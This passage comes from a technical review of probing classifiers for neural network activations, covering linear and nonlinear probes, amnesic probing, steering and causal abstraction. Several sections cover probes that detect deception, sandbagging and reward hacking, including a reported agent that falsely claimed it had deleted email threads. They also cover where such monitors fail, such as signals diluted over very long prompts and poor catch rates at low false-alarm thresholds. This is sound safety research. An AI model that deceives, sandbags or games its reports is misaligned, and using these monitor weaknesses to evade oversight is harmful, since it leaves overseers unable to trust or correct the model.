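They were less thorough with logistic regression, which they ran only with C = 1.0. It scored 0.728 on Gemma's validation questions, compared with 0.767 for LDA. With so much data, two good linear fits should usually score closer together than that, so a better-fitted logistic regression might narrow the gap to the multi-layer probe somewhat.

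The multi-layer probe had the highest score in five of the six transfer tests, but two of those wins were narrow. For Qwen on HaluEval, the difference of means scored 0.671, which was 0.007 behind. For Llama on PopQA, LDA with tuned shrinkage was 0.008 behind, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,420 test examples. In the sixth test, Qwen on PopQA, all three linear probes beat the multi-layer one. The difference of means did best there, at 0.672, although it had reached only 0.541 on TriviaQA validation questions.

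PopQA may be an unusual test because its questions are about obscure people and things, often with ambiguous names. On PopQA, 15.6% of Qwen's answers were requests to clarify which person or thing the user meant, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong. Only about 1% of its TriviaQA answers were such requests.

Bhandari and colleagues also argue that transfer needs many dimensions. They kept only the directions along which Gemma's activations were largest overall and retrained the multi-layer probe on those. With 16 directions, the probe kept 72% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA but none on PopQA, where it needed about 256 to match the full probe. However, this method ranks directions by the size of the activations along them, not by how well they predict correctness. If transfer depended on a single direction with little variation, the probe would still fail until hundreds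 of other directions were included. In Lee and colleagues' data, the difference-of-means direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance.

### Labels that record agreement

The labels are a more serious problem for the claim that correctness is not linear. Each answer can be correct or wrong, and the added word can be "True" or "False":

| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agrees |
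| Correct | False | Disagrees |
| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
| Wrong | False | Agrees |

This is the negation of XOR, so if the activation stores only the answer's correctness along one direction and the added word along another, a linear probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever its weights. A probe with two hidden units could reach 1.0.

A multi-layer probe would therefore beat a linear one on this task even if correctness had a good direction of its own. Its hidden layers would compare the answer's correctness with the added word, even if the model had not. The linear probes scored above 0.5, so the activations must hold something more than these two separate features. The model may make some of this comparison itself, since whether "True" fits after an answer depends on whether the answer is right. But the scores don't show how much of the multi-layer probe's additional 0.05 to 0.10 comes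 from the model.

Bhandari and colleagues chose these labels to stop probes from exploiting superficial clues such as answer length. Because each answer appears with both words, length alone doesn't predict the label. But a multi-layer probe can combine length with the added word. Suppose half the answers are short, and 70% of the short ones but only 30% of the long ones are correct. The rule "short and True, or long and False" then predicts agreement correctly 70% of the time. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may "implicitly perform an XOR-like operation" and remain vulnerable to such clues.

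Their transfer results don't settle whether the higher score is a real gain. If correctness and the added word each have a direction that works on all three sets of questions, a probe that learns to combine them on TriviaQA will also succeed on HaluEval and PopQA. The researchers didn't test this directly, but it follows from the labels.

Multi-layer probes trained on agreement transferred better than those trained on correctness, again in five of six tests. For Gemma on HaluEval, the agreement probe scored 0.745 and the correctness probe 0.654. But the correctness probes read the end of the answer, before any added word, so either the labels or the position could explain the difference. Adding "True" might cause the model to assess the answer.

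If the agreement probes depended on a comparison made by the model, they should fail at the end of the answer, where there is no word to compare with. On Gemma, the multi-layer probe still detected correct answers there with an AUROC of 0.703, which suggests that it was reading correctness itself. On Llama and Qwen, it did not do significantly better than chance, possibly because it relied on the model's comparison or because these models store correctness differently at the two positions.

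Researchers could settle this by training a linear probe and a multi-layer probe on only the examples that end in "True", where agreement and correctness are the same thing, and then doing the same for "False". If the linear probes now scored about as well as the multi-layer probes, the multi-layer probes' original advantage came from combining correctness with the added word. If the multi-layer probes still scored higher by a similar margin, the model would seem to encode correctness in a form that a linear probe cannot fully extract. Bhandari and colleagues trained linear probes directly on correctness at the end of the answer, but they show only validation curves, not test scores.

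### Small samples, images and genes

A hidden layer can also make a probe worse when there is little data. Hai and Li trained probes to predict which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions, such as men or women, from the activations of six language models. With 300 examples, a probe with one hidden layer beat logistic regression by more than 0.005 AUROC in only 4 of 72 settings, and its median score was 0.015 lower. The hidden-layer probe detected a signal in 53 settings, and logistic regression did so in 69.

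The study left little room for hidden layers to help, though. In a third of the settings, every sentence mentioned a group, and the linear probes already scored 1.000. In the others, most sentences mentioned no group and had random labels. When 30% of sentences mention a group, neither sentence in a random pair does 49% of the time, and no probe can rank those pairs better than chance. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.49/2, or 0.755, and the linear probes already scored between 0.67 and 0.73. All four gains occurred at this 30% level, and the largest was 0.035. Three were on BERT, whose linear probes were furthest below the maximum.

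The choice of linear fit mattered more than nonlinearity for image models as well. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes recognize attributes such as smiling from the activations of the image model DINOv2. Logistic regression scored 0.88 on photographs of faces and 0.91 on images of skin lesions, the same as two nonlinear classifiers. These were a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a pretrained transformer for tabular data, neither of which is a multi-layer probe of the usual kind. The difference of means, another linear fit, scored 0.83 and 0.86, so a comparison with that fit alone would have shown a nonlinear gain of 0.05 on both datasets.

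*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared linear and multi-layer probes on 11 models of DNA sequences and 13 tasks. Multi-layer probes scored 0.011 higher on average on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Changing only the penalty in logistic regression, from C = 0.01 to C = 100, moved every model's score by more than 0.011, and one model's by 0.199. HyenaDNA gained the most from a hidden layer, 0.052. Ledneva and colleagues suggest that its representations benefit from nonlinear probes. A badly chosen penalty could explain the gain equally well, because HyenaDNA's linear score was also among the most sensitive to the penalty, varying by 0.144.

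Hidden layers gave a more consistent advantage in *When gene summaries reveal the answers* (2026), a November study of how well gene representations predict known gene functions. A probe with one hidden layer beat a linear one by about 0.02 to 0.08 AUROC, depending on how the study grouped the genes and averaged the scores. The models still ranked in almost the same order with either probe, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

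## Which probes still work on new data

A company that uses a probe to flag harmful requests needs it to work on cases unlike its training data and to raise few false alarms, since nearly all requests are harmless. Selectivity and description length matter less here than they do to a researcher studying what a network represents, because the probe is equally useful whether the model already represented a request as harmful or the probe computed some of that itself. Probes suit this job because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, while having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the computation required.

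A linear probe on thousands of dimensions can fit accidental features of its training data in many ways, though in fewer ways than a more complex probe can. Its simplicity may therefore help it transfer to new data, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Linear probes for deception

The best-known result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 study of Llama-3.3-70B by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. As Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe it, the team tested several kinds of probe on transcripts in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, puts the study's AUROCs at 0.96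 to 0.999. Even so, the team did not think the probes robust enough to serve as a defense on their own, as Mahadik and Skapars (2026) note in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*

In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio reported a similar experiment with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each pair of training examples contained the same true fact, cut off five words before its end. Before the fact, one prompt told the assistant that it was honest and the other told it that it was deceptive. The probes read only the words of the fact. On facts left out of training, three of the five probes had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. On two new datasets pooled, the best probe, a logistic regression, reached 0.722.

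The probes scored very differently on the two datasets behind the pooled figure. In the smaller one, with 54 examples, the honest and deceptive answers are identical word for word, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes one of them a lie. The training data worked the same way, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In the larger one, with 742 examples, the situation is the same and the answers differ. The best score there was 0.706. The probes may have learned to detect traces of a deceptive setup earlier in the prompt rather than the lie itself.

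Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on that second dataset, and Bajwa and Poesio think the model's size is the most likely reason. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) also found that probes work better on larger models. Their linear probes did no better than chance at detecting deceptive arguments on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and over 90% on versions of those models trained to reason.

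Not every such gap should be put down to model size, though. Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, and their attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each token) scored 0.755 on data where an earlier probe on a 70B model had scored about 0.96. When the earlier researchers compared model sizes, they found AUROCs of 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. If that pattern carries over to Bajwa and Poesio's probes, size explains only a small part of the gap.

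### High AUROC, few catches

AUROC can also make a detector look much better than it is. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example with a conflicting order or a broken file. A language model then compared each agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent had done. One agent used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

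Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on its activations to detect false claims. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on a test set of 37 transcripts with false claims and 295 without.

| False-alarm threshold | Deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

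AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of cases caught against the false-alarm rate, from 0% to 100%. False-alarm rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector could catch nothing at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

For a monitor, performance at false-positive rates up to 1% may be all that matters. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive. A detector that catches 18.9% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 19 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

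The AgentDecept probe would probably do worse than this, because its thresholds apply to single turns and transcripts in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest transcripts at least once. Turns in the same transcript tend to resemble each other, which would lower that figure. The share of deceptive transcripts caught at the 1% threshold is also very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 9% to 34%, because the benchmark has only 37 of them.

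### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of probe designs for practical use. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples, nearly all short. They then tested the probes on multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and very long prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

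A probe that scores every token needs some way to combine the scores into one verdict, and the designs differ mainly in how they do this:

- The basic linear probe averages the scores of all the tokens.
- A second linear probe keeps a moving average as it reads and takes its highest value.
- The attention probe passes each activation through a small network with layers of 100 units, then takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations.
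- MultiMax uses the same kind of small network but takes the highest-scoring token for each of several scoring rules.
- The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for new probe designs. The figures in the table are percentages. The last column is a weighted error over all the test sets, with false alarms on ordinary prompts weighted most heavily.

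| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
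| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 2.0 |

Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens sits in a prompt of 900,000, and its tokens score +10 while the others score −1. The average is −0.999, almost exactly what it would be without the request. Learned weights help only up to a point. If the attention probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the request gets 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 1.6% in one of 900,000. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but in their results this probe raised none and missed most of the attacks.)

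Taking the maximum score avoids dilution but gives a long prompt many more chances to produce one high score by accident. The moving-average probe also raised alarms on 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The ten-token windows are a compromise, since several neighboring tokens must look suspicious together.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a hidden layer, because the attention probe differs from the basic linear probe in both its hidden layers and its learned weighting of tokens. Kramár and colleagues also describe a plain multi-layer probe that averages over tokens, and they report that MultiMax handles long inputs better than it does, but their main table doesn't include the plain probe.

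The linear baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. On public datasets with another model, Gemma-2 9B, the paper's own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression from earlier work and 0.98 for the attention probe. The paper attributes this to a training setup tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. A better fit removes most of the attention probe's apparent advantage on those datasets, but it would not fix dilution, which affects any probe that averages over a million tokens.

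Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe and AlphaEvolve's design nearly matched that error after training only on short data, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Combining a probe with a language model gave the lowest error, though the error bars are wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this deployment, but the rolling attention probe itself may not have gone into production.

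### Restricting a linear probe further

Some researchers have instead given linear probes less freedom. The difference of means is already restricted, because it fits no weights beyond the two class averages. The interpretability company Goodfire used it on simple synthetic code examples to find a signal of reward hacking, which is when a model games its score instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that these probes generalize well beyond their training data. But this result doesn't show that a more flexible probe would have done worse.

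Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested restriction more directly. They trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. Then they repeated this using only some of the first 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most.

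| Directions the probe could use | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15, chosen using labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is an upper limit, since a real monitor would have no labels from the new data. For the middle row, a language model described how the examples with the highest and lowest values along each direction differed, and estimated how widely that difference would apply. This method used no data from the new domains and recovered 78% of the possible improvement on one dataset and 25% on the other.

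Reducing the number of directions was not enough by itself. On both datasets, the directions with the most variance did far worse than the same number of well-chosen ones. Keeping the directions that the original probe relied on most gave about the same results as keeping all of them. A rank limit or a penalty on large weights reduces capacity without selecting for directions that transfer.

Mahadik and Skapars chose directions without labeled examples of deception. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a "spin doctor", seven honest ones, such as a "whistleblower", and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and took the first three principal components of those averages. A probe on these components takes three numbers as input instead of 3,072. This lowers its separating capacity, by Cover's count, from about 6,100 examples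 to eight.

These probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred badly. They sometimes did worse on new examples from their own training source. Both results would be expected if the discarded directions carried information specific to one dataset. But the ordinary probes used a default penalty and as few as 84 training examples, so fitting them better might narrow the difference.

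### Medical questions and learner essays

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated several kinds of new data that other studies mix together. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained probes on the textbook versions to predict whether an answer was correct. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook-style questions across four models.

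| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Other exam questions (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Other exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

A probe with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.037 higher on average than logistic regression. Mishra and colleagues call this no meaningful gain, because the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 comparisons. Each comparison used only 200 test examples, so the overlap is weak evidence that the gain is zero, but the gain was small.

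Clinical notes, full of abbreviations and sentence fragments, were the hardest style for every model. There the difference of means beat logistic regression by 0.070 on average. Mishra and colleagues blame the penalty on large weights for tying logistic regression too closely to the textbook style. The opposite is more likely. If the penalty is very strong, the weights are tiny and the probe gives every example a probability of about one half. The solution is then approximately

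w ≈ C × Σ (yᵢ − ½) xᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With equally large classes, this points in the same direction as the difference of means. A stronger penalty should therefore have brought logistic regression closer to the probe that did better. They used C = 1.0 with about 800 training examples, fewer than the number of dimensions, so the penalty may well have been too weak.

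Training on a mix of all four styles, with the same number of questions, also raised AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061. Cutoffs were much less stable than rankings. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a cutoff chosen on textbook questions could be useless on clinical notes even if the probe still ranked answers well.

Question format did not explain the large drop on MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 of its items to look like the training questions left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.559 compared with 0.561 before. Mishra and colleagues suspect the drop comes from how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written.

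*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar failure that also affected probes with hidden layers. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained three kinds of linear probe and two kinds of multi-layer probe to grade essays by language learners, using nine collections in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Average agreement was 0.587 on new essays from the same collections but 0.379 on essays from a collection left out of training. For a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word lengths, agreement fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

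Multi-layer probes usually worked better than linear ones on new data in these tests. Averaged over layers, the multi-layer classifier beat logistic regression on unseen collections for six of the seven models, though only by 0.014 to 0.034. Multi-layer probes for factual correctness also transferred better in most tests, but the labels favored a hidden layer. More expressive probes can't fix every failure. Haralambiev argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some forms of misalignment are undetectable by any efficient probe, linear or not.

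The essay collections show how a probe can score well without learning much about the property. In the Italian collection, 775 of 806 essays belong to two adjacent levels. A probe can therefore place nearly all of them within one level of the right grade just by detecting that they are in Italian, and both linear and multi-layer probes can learn to do this.

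## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can be accurate and selective even if the model never uses the property it detects. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron to the copy, whose activation is −1 if a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the two models give the same output for every input. A probe that read only this neuron would detect gender perfectly. It would also be very selective, since a number with two possible values barely helps a probe memorize random labels.

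### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) looked for something similar in real networks. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs. They made two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the original data.

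They then froze the networks and trained probes with one hidden layer of 200 units on other sentences in which the property varied. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Network trained on a random sample | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
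| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four network designs, holding a property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Memorized words can't explain this, because the words that determined the label in the probe's test data never appeared in its training data.

Most of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the vectors started at random instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same design trained on all the data. But the networks that started with random vectors learned about tense equally well, or nearly so, whether or not it could help (63.8% with the random sample and 63.1% with constant tense).

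Some present-tense sentences probably remained after filtering, because the automatic tense labels matched those in the probing dataset only 89% of the time. A network might also use a past-tense ending to find the verb, even if every verb has one. Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task avoids both problems. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and half the strings had a "c" inserted at a random later position. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller activations retained less information about it.

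### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and measuring how the predictions changed. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final activations, then projected out the directions the classifier used. They repeated both steps on what was left until a new classifier did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label, a method called iterative nullspace projection. Finally, they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

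Removing many directions does damage no matter what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In the table, BERT sees the whole sentence and has to reproduce each word. It normally gets 94% of them right. Accuracies are in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
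|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe detects the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. The result for dependency information is much harder to interpret, because removing it meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions was almost as destructive.

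Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and its effect on word prediction. This is weak evidence about probes in general, because they tested only six properties and removed very different numbers of directions for them. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that high accuracy doesn't imply the model uses the property, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this.

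When BERT had to predict a hidden word from context, removing information about the 12 tags lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was greatest for grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one group of sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

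Removing a property may also remove information correlated with it. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its final step. This fully restored accuracy for the 12 tags, which suggests that the missing tags accounted for the damage. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had taken out other information as well.

The method removes only what a linear classifier can use, so nonlinear traces may remain, as they did after Steier's subtraction. BERT's layers can apparently use such traces. When Elazar and colleagues left the word visible and removed the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, linear probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A null result also applies only to the computation after the removal, because BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer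 use them at the last.

### What a direction makes possible

These experiments depend on linear probes. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has one weight vector. Scaled to length 1, this vector w gives a researcher three simple ways to edit an activation h:

- Remove the property: h − (h·w)w
- Add to it: h + aw, where a is the strength of the push
- Swap in its value from another input's activation h′: h + ((h′ − h)·w)w

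No single vector can be added to every activation to make a probe with a hidden layer answer "yes", because the change that raises the probe's score depends on the activation. For example, the output of the two-unit XOR probe rises until a + b reaches 1 and then falls, so increasing a raises the output for some activations and lowers it for others.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues got around this in their Othello study by computing a separate edit for each activation. They chose a board that differed from the real one in one square and measured the multi-layer probe's loss against that board. They then adjusted the activation by gradient descent, leaving the probe and the model fixed:

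h ← h − α × (gradient of the loss with respect to h)

Here α is the step size. They edited several successive layers because later layers could otherwise recompute the original board from the earlier moves. They then compared the model's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from more than 2.5 to about 0.1, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

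This is strong evidence of use, because an edit that changed only the probe's output would not have produced the right new set of legal moves. But it doesn't show that the representation is nonlinear. A disc's color is the product u × p, where u is its ownership and p is the player to move, so the gradient of color with respect to u is p. Gradient descent through the probe can therefore push u one way on black's turns and the other way on white's, which edits a linear feature. Nanda and colleagues later changed the model's moves just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction from a linear probe.

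### Deleting one direction

Researchers often delete only the one direction a probe found. If the model still performs well, they conclude that it doesn't need the property. Jiang points out that this conclusion assumes the deletion removed the property, which researchers can check by training a new probe on the edited activations.

Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as the activation (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), which still contains y, so a new probe can read it perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate but doesn't change if it uses the second.

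Jiang ran this check on small networks trained to track nesting depth, parity (whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far) and rearrangements of three objects. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

Deleting one direction lowered the networks' performance by at most 4.9% on parity and rearrangements, which misleadingly suggested that the networks didn't depend on what the probes had found. Jiang then repeatedly removed directions, as Elazar and colleagues had done. In nine of ten combinations of network and task, this destroyed between 78% and 98% of the network's above-chance accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions destroyed at most 4%.

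Nesting depth was harder to test because probes could still decode it after Jiang had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. Removing 100 random dimensions destroyed 59% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy. The comparison was much clearer with 32 directions removed, when removing the probes' directions destroyed 83% of that accuracy and removing random ones destroyed 4%.

Jiang argues that neither a large nor a small drop in performance shows whether a model needs a property. This is right about necessity, but a large drop can still be evidence that the model uses the property. If deleting the first coordinate of (y, y) ruins the model's performance and deleting random directions doesn't, the model was using the copy that the probe found. The refitting test therefore weakens claims that a model doesn't use a property more than claims that it does.

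Even repeated removal can give ambiguous results. In one run on parity, after 23 directions were removed, a new probe's accuracy was 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the removal did not hurt the network's performance. The network may not have needed parity at that layer, or it may have kept it in a nonlinear form.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be the wrong place to intervene. In a version of the language model Pythia-160M trained on nesting depth, probes were most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

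### Reading and steering favor different directions

Adding a direction to change a model's behavior is called steering. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that reads a property best also steers best. They used three language models and the family of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where δ and Σ are the class difference and covariance matrix used in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to LDA's, while a very large one gives the difference of means. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

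For both truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews, in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best reading direction was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best reading directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best reading direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means.

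A likely reason is that the best probe uses some coordinates only to cancel noise. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the classes differ only in the first coordinate, but moving along the LDA direction changes the second by 0.9 for every 1 it changes the first.

The disadvantage varied in size. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the difference of means. An intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect, but most of this gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for reading and steering. They didn't test trained probes such as logistic regression. Still, if steering along an accurate probe's direction has a weak effect, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

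### The capacity problem in causal tests

Some researchers test whether a network follows a whole proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

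To test this, a researcher runs the network on this sentence and on one in which the first person gives. The researcher then takes the part of the second run's activation thought to record who gives and puts it in place of the same part in the first run. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The test's accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the algorithm's answer. This approach is called causal abstraction.

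The researcher first has to find the right part of the activation to swap. A learned, invertible function called an alignment map transforms the activation into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates, then applies the inverse function to turn the result back into an activation. Most work uses a rotation as the map. Using a rotation assumes that the network stores variables along directions, as using a linear probe does. An invertible neural network can serve as a nonlinear map.

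Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, some map gives a perfect score for any algorithm that solves the task. The proof has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
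- The network solves the task.

Because each activation identifies its input, an unlimited map can work like a lookup table. For every swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map and the network's later layers together then give the same answers as the algorithm, even if the network never computed the algorithm's variables.

In experiments, nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy on the name task even with Pythia models that had random weights, which cannot do the task and so fail the last condition. On the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, rotations, which are linear, came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues saw this as a reason to favor linear maps but could not justify the preference formally. They directly compare the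 problem of which maps to allow to the debate over probe capacity. Intervening on the model doesn't avoid that problem if the map can do the computation itself.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher can learn such a map from limited data. For one algorithm on a simpler task, even the nonlinear maps stayed near chance. On the name task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the training and test names were different. An ordinary split of the data would not have revealed this failure. Testing on new names is equivalent to testing a probe on new word types.

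*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and even counts these contrived matches as implementations in a minimal sense, since they let a researcher control the output. But it argues that a good explanation should also generalize, predicting what a network will do with new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't fix in advance how complex a map may be. According to the paper, the answer will probably vary between tasks and kinds of network.

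Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either, as *Parasite Features* shows with the extra gender neuron. Let g be that neuron's activation and n the model's coordinate for grammatical number, with higher values leading to plural verbs. Swapping the value along the diagonal between g and n changes both coordinates by

((g′ − g) + (n′ − n)) / 2

where g′ and n′ come from the other sentence. If both subjects are singular, n′ = n. Swapping from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then raises n by (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, which may be enough to make the verb plural. The model appears to choose the verb's number by the subject's gender, although it never uses the neuron.

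Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in a real model, Pythia-1b, without adding a neuron. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which can stretch them. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

They found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition, where a researcher might reasonably expect the model to track whether to carry a one. Their map could change the model's answer by ten, as if it had switched the carry on or off. But deleting the two coordinates the map used only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. By Jiang's argument, the model may still have used the carry, since other directions may also have encoded it.

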